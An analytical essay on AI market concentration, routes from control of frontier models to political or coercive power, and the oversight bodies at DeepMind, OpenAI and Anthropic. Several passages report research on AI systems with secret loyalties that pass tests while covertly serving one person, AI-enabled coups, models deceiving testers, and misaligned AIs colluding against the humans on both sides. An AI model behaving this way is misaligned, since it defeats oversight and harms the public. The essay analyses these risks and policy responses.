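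A court would not accept any of these as a market, because defining one requires asking what customers could switch to if prices rose. A bank that needs the best coding agent may have two or three possible suppliers, while a shop that wants a chatbot for its website may have dozens. The index is useful here mainly as a warning against relying on a single figure for the concentration of "AI".

### How far apart the models are

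Rivals' models have stayed close in capability, however compute is divided among the companies. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, which relies on Epoch's own capabilities index. The average gap on that index was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A developer that released nothing for half a year might therefore see its best model matched by one that anyone could download.

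The evidence for the leading closed models is more indirect. Anthropic overtook a much larger rival within months and then had a quarter in which its own models compared poorly. In May 2026 Epoch thought that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents but "definitely not out of the race". If one developer had a long and secure lead, its rivals' positions would probably not change so much. However, outsiders can score only the models they can use, so these comparisons leave out any system a developer keeps for itself. A lead of a few months, which may matter little to someone buying software, may also matter a great deal to someone who wants to break into computer networks.

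Prices fell steeply in the first years after ChatGPT. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that OpenAI cut the cost of generating output by 92% between March 2023 and October 2024. It compares the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Some observers thought the leading laboratories had almost reached that point.

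The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% over the first months of the year, as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity. Anthropic reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, excluding stock-based pay, and then it fell back into loss. A company that cannot stay profitable on $17 billion of revenue a quarter does not look like a comfortable monopolist, although it may be spending its gains on the next model.

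INET's article also counted 14 companies that had produced a model better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024. That number is weak evidence that the field is open, although people still cite it as such. GPT-4 was by then 19 months old, and catching up with an old model is much cheaper than building a new one. The best models are now far better than GPT-4. Because open-weight models are only four months behind them, more than 14 companies could probably now match the best model of 19 months ago, in many cases by adapting an open-weight model. Far fewer could afford to train the next leading model. Epoch now thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are consolidating the industry, though in 2023 it would not have assumed that OpenAI or its kind of model would come to dominate.

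### Why the layers disagree

A developer pays the huge cost of training a frontier model before it has sold anything. Running the finished model for one more customer costs little by comparison. When several developers have models of similar quality, each can win business by cutting its price toward that low running cost, which benefits customers. But prices that low do not pay for the next training run, so the developer has to get the money from investors or from a parent company with another business. Training also keeps getting more expensive. INET's article estimates that developers increased the compute behind frontier models about fourfold every year for 15 years.

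Competition among frontier AI developers helps to reduce their number. The harder they compete on price and quality, the more outside money each one needs, and the fewer companies can raise it. Customers may see four or five good models and falling prices while the number of firms able to keep competing shrinks.

The owners of data centres can profit whichever model wins. The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to gain from AI because every developer needs more and more cloud capacity. Open-weight models only partly reduce dependence on these companies, whose clouds offer those models too. A company that drops Claude for a free Chinese model may still pay the same cloud provider to run it. Models small enough to run on a personal computer don't need the cloud, but they are well short of the frontier.

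INET's article lists other forces that could tip the market toward a few winners. Better models attract more users, whose data can improve the models further, and customers get used to one system and find it hard to switch. A leading developer might also use its AI to speed up research on the next generation. Anthropic's prospectus cites this mechanism as a reason to fear being second. As of late 2026, a four-month lag is little sign that any developer has gained a large lead this way, though that would be less reassuring if the leaders were not releasing their best systems.

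### Four ways the market could go

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that whether the rivalry between models lasts depends on how easily customers can swap one model for another and how much capital a developer needs to catch up with the leaders. Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, combines the possibilities into four scenarios for European policymakers. He does not say which he thinks is most likely.

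In "Generic AI", models are interchangeable and cheap to build, like medicines whose patents have expired. Many companies reach the frontier, and the profits go to those that make applications and can get them to customers. In "Brent Crude AI", models are also interchangeable but very expensive to produce, like oil. Only a few giant producers remain, and value concentrates in infrastructure. In "Specialized Frontiers", general-purpose models are interchangeable, but some companies hold lasting leads in particular fields, such as industrial engineering, because they have data that others cannot get. "Big AI" is the scenario the critics fear most. Each generation of models needs more compute, private data and capital than the last, and the few developers that can afford it earn oligopoly profits.

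Gahntz argues that only "Big AI" would justify the valuations of the frontier developers. Investors who bought at those valuations were therefore, in effect, betting on concentration. He also says that the suppliers of chips and compute win in all four scenarios, and he finds a risk of excessive concentration in each, though in different places. He therefore recommends measures that would help in almost any outcome, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

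The capital figures make the two scenarios with cheap AI look distant, because those scenarios need the cost of training and running a capable model to fall sharply, and spending is rising. It is harder to tell whether "Brent Crude AI" or "Big AI" is more likely. A four-month lag suggests that models are becoming interchangeable, but customers have behaved as if they were not. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in a quarter when its models had fallen behind, whereas a refinery would change its oil supplier within weeks if another offered better oil at the same price. Perhaps Anthropic's customers still thought Claude was better for their work. Or perhaps they had built their software around it and could not easily leave, which, unlike a preference for Claude, would give Anthropic power over them.

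In "Big AI", the critics' first premise is right about both the concentration and the companies. In "Brent Crude AI", the field is just as concentrated, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia hold the strongest position, so a policy aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic would miss most of that concentration.

### What a crash would do

All of this assumes that funding continues. In November 2026, Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compared a possible AI crash to the busts that hit the American railroads. Such a crash could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals.

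If investors lost confidence in OpenAI or Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Amazon could buy them. Both developers depend on outside investors, and Anthropic has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute, a commitment that would remain even if it could no longer raise the money. The three larger companies have income from other businesses. They also own the data centres where the developers run their models, so they would know the assets well and could offer to forgive a debt as part of the price.

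The railroads give the argument some historical support. Railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at its peak in the early 1870s it took nearly 5% of American GDP, according to *Fortune*. Epoch puts worldwide capital spending on AI at about 3% of American GDP in 2026. The railroad industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. But that took about thirty years, and bankers such as J.P. Morgan led much of it by reorganising bankrupt lines. The precedent is better evidence that a bust concentrates ownership than that the strongest competitor ends up as the owner.

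The hyperscalers might also be unable to buy. Epoch notes that capital spending now takes up most of their operating profits, so a collapse in demand for AI would leave them with half-used data centres. The Princeton article suggests that open-weight models could still be useful after a crash, since anyone could keep building on them, though it adds that they would need supportive regulation.

Merger law would be the obvious obstacle to the outcome Wheeler fears. On the compute shares above, a purchase of Anthropic by Google would add about 1,000 points to the index, ten times the increase needed to presume harm under American guidelines. But the guidelines also include a defense for mergers with failing companies. If Anthropic were about to collapse and there were no other buyer that posed less of a threat to competition, Google could argue that blocking the deal would not preserve competition,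 since Anthropic would disappear anyway. Regulators would have a stronger case before the crash, while there were still other buyers and other sources of compute.

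## How control of the best models could become power over others

A company that controls one of the best AI models can charge for it, set conditions on its use, spend the profits on politics, or keep the most capable version for itself. Any of these could give it power over other people, and people resist each in a different way. Customers can switch to a rival, voters can turn against candidates who take AI money, and a government can change the law or send in the police. So it makes sense to test the critics' second premise, that control of the models brings power over others, together with their third, that this power lacks adequate checks.

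In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call concentration extreme when AI lets a few people acquire power, those people use it to disempower the majority, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A business that overpays for Claude because it cannot easily leave has lost some freedom, but its situation does not meet this definition because a new supplier or a new law could restore that freedom.

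### Customers who cannot easily switch

A business that adopts an AI system gradually fits its data, workflows, security procedures and staff training to it. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that moving to another supplier means redoing much of that work. If the move would cost a bank $10 million, the supplier can raise the bank's total bill over its expected stay by almost $10 million before leaving becomes cheaper. The switching cost gives the supplier power over the bank but also limits that power, and the limit falls if a rival offers to pay for the move.

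Marciniak's article reviews other people's research and does not measure switching costs. The models themselves seem easy to swap. In June 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable", and in November OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one capability index and trailed it by three points on another, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #195*. A customer who leaves either company gives up little quality. But Anthropic's revenue kept growing even in the quarter when its models had fallen behind.

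Dependence on an AI company may be most worrying when the customer is a government. A tax authority or an army cannot rebuild its systems in a month, and it belongs to the state that is supposed to regulate the supplier. Stead and Hobbs argue that a company whose models or computing capacity become indispensable to governments could use that position to "dictate terms" and resist regulation. A minister who needs a company's AI to defend the national power grid will hesitate before fining it. Because dependence weakens the government's check on the company as well as raising the price, a government has a reason to pay extra for a second supplier even when the first one is better.

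### Terms of use and model behaviour

AI companies also make rules through their terms of service, which set what research is allowed, how long the company keeps customers' data, what content is acceptable and when an account can be suspended. Marciniak calls this "private governance". The decisions are legally private contracts, but in practice they can work like public rules. Researchers can switch suppliers if one small company bans a type of security research, but a ban by every leading developer has much the same effect as a law, without a vote by any legislature.

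Marciniak thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when four conditions hold at once: the service matters for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to get them reviewed. If a company closes a programmer's AI account without explanation, three of the four may well hold. But the programmer can usually replace the provider the same day by opening an account with a competitor or running an open-weight model. Replaceability is therefore the condition to watch, and it depends directly on how close rivals stay to the best models.

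The law offers limited help. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Customers cannot use it to challenge every decision a private company makes, so they have to rely on narrower laws on data protection, digital markets and AI. Marciniak also says that concentration alone does not violate anyone's rights, and that large firms can provide good and widely available services.

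A developer can also enforce a rule by training the model to refuse requests that break it, instead of relying on customers to obey the terms of use. Training also affects which facts a model mentions first and how it handles political questions, and users cannot easily see this. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an invented scenario set in the 2030s in which the president proposes blocking a merger of two AI companies. Citizens ask their AI advisers about it, and the advisers, most of them weaker versions of the two companies' own models, argue persuasively for the merger.

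The scenario is fiction, and a hidden bias in favour of the developer is only one possibility. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a more hopeful one, in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, work that used to take time and expertise. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein, 2026) likewise finds that AI helps authoritarian governments repress people but also helps activists organise and expose corruption. Page's argument assumes that AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally. It also requires each citizen's agent to serve that citizen's interests. As long as several good models exist, users can compare their answers, and a developer that slants its model risks getting caught.

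Outside researchers could also catch a biased chatbot, but many lack the computing capacity to reproduce developers' claims about frontier models. Some universities depend on the same firms for cloud credits and partnerships. Marciniak worries that this dependence steers research toward topics that suit the companies' platforms. This problem is slower and less dramatic than a biased chatbot, but probably more common.

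### Political influence bought with wealth

At the close of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, in November 2026, its founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion. That was slightly more than the combined net worth of the poorest third of American households, according to figures from the financier Steven Rattner reported in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). About 5,300 people held the Anthropic stakes, an average of roughly $82 million each. The poorest third comprised about 45 million families, with an average of $9,600 each. The comparison has limits, since many of these families have debts that cancel out what they own, and share prices can fall. But it gives an idea of how much money could go into politics. A fund of $100 million would take about 0.02% of those shareholdings.

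*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how such wealth could reinforce itself without anyone plotting to take power. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI have a reason to resist laws that would slow the replacement. In this account, they spend some of their profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and the friendlier rules that result bring them more profits to spend the same way.

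The American elections of 2026 give reason not to assume that the AI industry's political spending works. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the industry's political committee, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter, and that by October committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of funds. Some of the pro-safety money was also linked to an AI company, Anthropic, so the result is stronger evidence of the limits of one campaign than of the limits of AI wealth in general.

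A deeper worry would remain even if elections were honest. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has kept states roughly in line with human interests, and that it would fade if AI did the work and taxes on AI profits paid for the state. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, described one possible result on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

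For now, AI companies' wealth looks like an ordinary source of political influence, of the kind that oil companies and banks have had for a century. Anthropic's entire revenue, about $67 billion a year at the autumn 2026 rate, equals little more than 1% of US federal revenue, and most citizens can still withhold their labour. AI wealth would become a new kind of influence only if AI replaced most human work and a few companies kept the proceeds, and we are a long way from that.

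### Capabilities that nobody else has

The route most specific to AI starts with a small technical lead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that a lead of that size could matter far more once AI does most of the research that improves AI.

Suppose developer A is two months ahead of developer B when A's models become good enough to take over its research, and that this makes A's progress ten times as fast. (The tenfold figure is an illustration and does not come from Cotra.) B, still working at the normal pace, reaches the same point two months later and speeds up as well, but by then A's lead has grown from two months of ordinary progress to twenty.

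| Pace of progress | Value of a two-month lead, in months of normal progress | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 4 |
| Twice normal | 4 | 8 |
| Ten times normal | 20 | 40 |

If both developers continue at ten times the normal pace, the gap stays at twenty months of normal-pace progress, although B reaches each level only two calendar months after A. If A keeps accelerating, the gap grows. If A runs into problems that even its AI researchers find hard, B can close some of the gap.

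The middle row of the table is no longer hypothetical. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). At that pace a two-month lead is worth four months of the old progress, which is far less than twenty, and a rival whose research speeds up at the same time falls no further behind. Still, two years earlier a reader could have dismissed the whole argument as speculation about a feedback loop that had not started.

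Cotra describes two ways a company could use a very large lead. It could sell its AI to everyone, including the police and the military, who would need it to defend themselves against other AI. They would then depend on one supplier, and if that supplier had trained its models to obey its chief executive, the state's own systems would obey the chief executive rather than the state. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons, which Cotra thinks could become a real threat to the American military.

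The arithmetic is the most solid part of this argument, and the step from a research lead to defeating an army is much weaker. Twenty months of ordinary progress is a large lead, but a company would still need land, materials and people to build factories and missiles, and luck to avoid being noticed. 80,000 Hours, which takes the danger very seriously, also counts secret military build-ups among the more "sci-fi" possibilities. Hacking is a nearer concern because the company would need hardly any physical equipment beyond the computers it already has.

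A company may also lose its lead if rivals steal its methods. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026 and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A rival with stolen methods would still need enough chips to use them. According to 80,000 Hours, rivals could also catch up if the acceleration never comes or ends quickly, or if the most important methods are cheap enough for many companies. Nobody knows how fast progress will be once AI does most of the research, and Cotra says repeatedly that her conclusion depends on it.

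She proposes two rules. One would require AI companies to let anyone buy the models they use internally. In the example above, B could then buy A's new research model on the day A started using it. Both companies would speed up together, and B would stay behind by two months of ordinary progress, which would take about six days at the new pace. The rule would work only if A charged a reasonable price, had enough computing capacity to serve B, and could not forbid customers from using the model for AI research.

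Cotra's rule would also have drawbacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. This gave a private company the power to decide who could defend themselves early. But Cotra's rule would have forced Anthropic to choose between selling the model to everyone, including criminals, and not using it at all.

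Cotra's other proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. The rule aims to let a company keep its technical lead but prevent it from using that lead to seize power. It would offer less protection against a government that can rewrite the law. Cotra says both rules need a third party to verify compliance. That inspector would need access to a company's most closely guarded systems.

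### Loyal machines and secret loyalties

Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers who can refuse to shoot, civil servants who can refuse to sign, and workers who can strike. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence and allow a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they identify three risk factors.

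One route to such power is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president could insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law, and the robots would then carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about such systems but think competitive pressure could lead them to deploy the systems before adequate safeguards are in place. After a coup, loyal AI could also do the work of civil servants and others who went on strike. The new ruler would not need to keep supporters happy, because AI could replace them too.

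Another risk factor is secret loyalty. An AI system could behave lawfully in every test while covertly serving one person. Company leaders are the most dangerous source of such systems, according to the report. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with loyal AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and no one else would know. Those models would help design their successors, so a few compromised systems could corrupt an entire AI workforce, including the systems that customers such as armies would install.

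The employees of AI companies are therefore an important check. Today a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would have to get it past many engineers, any of whom could resign or go to the press. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter shows that such employees sometimes speak out. But Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI already "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. If AI takes over more of this work and fewer people understand how a company trains its models, fewer could raise the alarm.

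The last risk factor is exclusive access to superhuman abilities in persuasion, strategic planning, hacking or weapons design. People with this access could gain power step by step until they were strong enough for a coup. Cotra has a similar worry, but Davidson and colleagues also include senior government officials, who could have such access without running an AI company.

They recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's models turn out to have secret loyalties, another supplier's models may still work for the public.

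The report describes what AI might make possible, so evidence from today's models cannot directly confirm or refute it. Its account of why rulers need helpers is convincing. Most of the doubt is about whether AI will become able to replace nearly all of those helpers, including in jobs that require physical presence, because until it can, a would-be ruler still has to persuade many people.

### Whether a government could stop a company

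An obvious objection is that companies are subject to governments. A state can seize a data centre, arrest an executive or cut off the electricity, and no AI company has an army. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 and posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the most specific estimates available, and this objection has a large effect on them. The paper puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%.

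The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI reliably does what the people who control it intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both conditions hold would get about 11.5% from these scenarios, plus whatever they add for cases where the conditions fail. Most of the 23% comes from scenarios in which a head of government takes part. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or an elected leader allies with a top AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because, in the author's view, a company's home government can notice it becoming too powerful and could stop it.

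The author produced these numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and another careful person could follow the same method and arrive at 5% or 50%. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the figures, because the author gives a reason for it that readers can assess.

A government can stop a company only if it notices the danger in time, wants to act, and does not depend too heavily on the company. Noticing is hard when the most capable model exists only inside the company. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 does not help much. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. By contrast, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe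 California's November proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories. Such monitors could greatly strengthen the argument that governments can stop a company.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude has already shown that the American government is willing to punish an AI company that crosses it. That may reassure people who fear companies more than governments. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, commented that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that a president might then decide what values the leading models have and when companies may release them.

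An alliance between a president and an AI company is more worrying than either alone, because each has what the other lacks. The company has the models and could make them loyal. The president has legal authority, commands the armed forces and can call off the regulators. The estimate for company leaders is low because the government could stop the company, but that protection disappears if the president is the company's ally. Courts, legislatures, US states and rival developers would then have to stop the alliance. In an interview with Qureshi for the same podcast, Hadshar said she would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, so that a court or parliament would have its own AI if it had to face a president who was using one.

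Even a successful coup would not by itself give anyone control of the whole world. Davidson and colleagues suggest in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the leading AI country first, probably the United States, and then expand from there. 80,000 Hours thinks the path from capturing one institution to controlling all important decisions might still be long. It also notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups, though that record comes from a world in which coups needed many people.

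Arguments that market concentration could lead to catastrophe depend on several steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step on such a path needs its own evidence. For example, a company might have to gain a long lead, a few people would have to control its AI, the government would have to fail to stop them, they would have to take over a country, and their rule would have to spread and last. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have only about a 17% chance. The total risk would be higher, because other sequences could lead to the same outcome. Much of the harm would also come before the last step. A company that could ignore the government for five years would be a serious problem even if someone then stopped it.

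### Equal rivals or time for safety

If a long lead is dangerous, the natural remedy is to keep several companies level with one another, but Cotra sees two difficulties with this. It is hard to engineer precisely, and it conflicts with the aim of preventing AI systems from escaping human control, because companies in a closer race have less time to make their models safe.

A developer might find its new model deceiving its testers and need two months to work out why. If it has a two-month lead, it can stop, fix the problem and resume level with its nearest rival, but without a lead it would resume two months behind. At ten times the normal pace, the same pause would leave it twenty months of ordinary progress behind. Faster progress therefore increases both the value of a lead and the progress lost in a pause by the same factor. The same months of lead that could give a company power over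 everyone else could instead go to safety work.

Cotra's rule on selling internal models has this problem. In the example, it would put a rival about six days behind the leader. That would ease worries about the leader's power, but it would also give the leader only about six days for safety work before losing first place. Her rule on obeying the law looks better in this respect, because the leader could keep its two-month lead without being able to use it against the public. But that rule depends on being able to train a model to obey the law reliably and to check that the training worked, which is part of what the extra time is for.

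The European think tank CFG sees open-weight models as a way to prevent concentrated power, but adds that society then needs strong defences against misuse, since anyone can run them. 80,000 Hours includes among its arguments against working on concentrated power that concentration might reduce some other risks from AI.

A lead gives a company time to be careful, but a developer two months ahead might use that time to get four months ahead instead of working on safety. Spreading control of AI among several groups also offers less protection against the AI itself than one might hope. Cotra points out that the American and Chinese militaries could end up with separately built AI systems that are both badly misaligned, and that these systems might cooperate against the humans on both sides even if their goals differed.

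A rule that slowed every leading developer equally would give them all time without lengthening anyone's lead. It would need to cover Chinese developers too, or at least those close enough to catch up during the slowdown. It would also need an enforcer that could inspect the companies. Without such an enforcer, each company has to choose between safety work and its place in the race, and the public has to rely on whatever limits the companies set for themselves.

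## Oversight bodies at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all worried about ordinary commercial owners controlling very powerful AI, and each company tried to create a body that could overrule its owners. DeepMind never got one. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive in 2023, and most of the directors responsible were gone within a week. At Anthropic, a trust has gained seats on the board as the company has grown, but it has not yet openly clashed with the company's management.

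People who feared that the wrong company would control AI started OpenAI and Anthropic, adding two competitors to the race. Olson told Hendrix that Elon Musk helped start OpenAI partly because Google had bought DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them.

### Money and votes

A share in a company usually carries an economic stake and a vote. The economic stake is a claim on the company's profits and on the price if someone buys the company. The vote matters most in elections to the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. Whoever can decide those elections has voting control. Companies can issue shares that carry only one of these rights.

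Anthropic's founders have a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. The seven founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A separate block of 846.8 million shares makes up about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in all, so the founders together own about 10%. Their 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share that earns nothing, which they hold through a company of their own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic created another class of shares for its business partners, including Amazon and Google, with full economic rights and almost no votes.

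Voting rights without a financial stake suit a body that is supposed to protect the public, because its members gain nothing from higher profits. This arrangement also suits founders who want to keep control after selling or giving away most of their shares.

### DeepMind and the owner who said no

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's founders then spent several years trying to make their laboratory a separate entity. Olson told Hendrix that they wanted it to become a "global interest corporation", something like a charity or a United Nations agency. An ethics board of very senior outsiders would govern the company if it ever reached AGI. DeepMind approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and some candidates agreed to serve. Google refused to let the laboratory go, and in 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended.

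Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still turn Google down. Afterwards they could threaten to resign, but they could not take the company with them. They also depended on Google for research funding. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money and computers, quite possibly another technology company.

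The race to sell generative AI cannot explain this failure, because the talks ended more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A company that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a laboratory has enough reason to keep it even without rivals. However, Google's side is less well known than DeepMind's, because Olson spoke to people who had worked at the laboratory.

Competition did influence Google's decision to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Google said the combination would speed up its progress. The merger made DeepMind more central to Google's business, but Google had already turned down the plan for independence.

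### OpenAI's charter and the cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation without shareholders. In its 2018 charter, it promised to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

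The charter doesn't define "unduly", and it gives outsiders no way to enforce either promise. Both depended on the non-profit's directors, who chose their own successors.

A year later OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take money from investors but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it did this because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, more than it could raise in donations.

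The cap limited investors' returns and left control with the non-profit's board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), by two legal scholars at Harvard, calls such directors "self-appointed mission guardians". These directors decide how much profit to sacrifice for the mission, and investors cannot replace them.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him there. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted him out left the board.

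OpenAI's directors formally held all the power, and Microsoft had no vote on the board despite investing billions of dollars. But the board could not stop staff from leaving. If the chief executive and nearly all the researchers can start work the following week at a company with its own data centres, the directors keep control of only an office and some models that will soon be out of date. Many employees also owned equity. Fried and Reiter cite an argument that employees paid in shares will care more about a company's profits than its social mission.

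Competition therefore contributed to the board's defeat, because a wealthy company was ready to hire the people who were leaving. Critics usually describe a different mechanism, in which managers drop a safeguard to keep up with a rival.

Accounts differ on what the board was trying to do. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission required it. If the review is right, we can learn little from the episode about how the board would have handled a dangerous model. It is still good evidence of how hard it was to remove a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep.

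Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors, partners, founders and staff who all want profits. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but they draw on OpenAI's case to warn that guardians may also do too much, hurting both investors and their own cause. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed the company, and many of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

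The other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Their decision led to a long fight, which ended with Unilever giving the partner everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

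Two companies are a small sample, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. OpenAI's case also fits the standard criticism at least as well. Its directors took one drastic step, but it was undone by the pressure from staff and investors that critics had predicted.

### What OpenAI gave up in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in place of its claim to all profits above the cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft received about 27%.

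Whether the foundation got a good price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the foundation would have received under each arrangement if the investors' caps had added up to $500 billion (an invented figure).

| Total value of OpenAI | Non-profit's share under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
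| $3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $780 billion |

The foundation's stake is worth more than the old profit cap would have given it if OpenAI does moderately well, but much less if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. The cap would have moved the most money to the public's side in that second case, which is the one that people who fear concentrated power worry about. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some of the difference.

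OpenAI's foundation kept a larger share of the control than of the money. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that this arrangement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants.

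But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Aprill said that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the business's board without a vote. The committee's right to stop a release is the strongest formal check at any of the three companies, but if the committee used it, it would face the same staff and investors as the directors did in 2023.

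OpenAI has cited both money and rivals as reasons for the change. In December 2024 the company said that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could halve an investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the profit cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong AGI companies.

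Altman's statement is some of the best evidence for the decision version of crowding out, the claim that companies drop safeguards because of competition. By his account, a developer without rivals could have kept the cap. His explanation was convenient, since removing the cap also made OpenAI's shares more valuable, and SoftBank's condition would have been a strong reason on its own to remove it. But investors could insist on ordinary shares partly because they could invest in another AI company instead, so the cost of compute and the race are hard to separate here.

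The restructuring removed the cap but left the non-profit in control of the board. Investors had little reason to want that control, but Fried and Reiter explain that OpenAI could not easily remove it because the company had started as a non-profit supervised by Delaware and California. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states before the restructuring could go ahead. The founders' decision to form a charity in 2015 gave public officials a say that they do not have over most companies.

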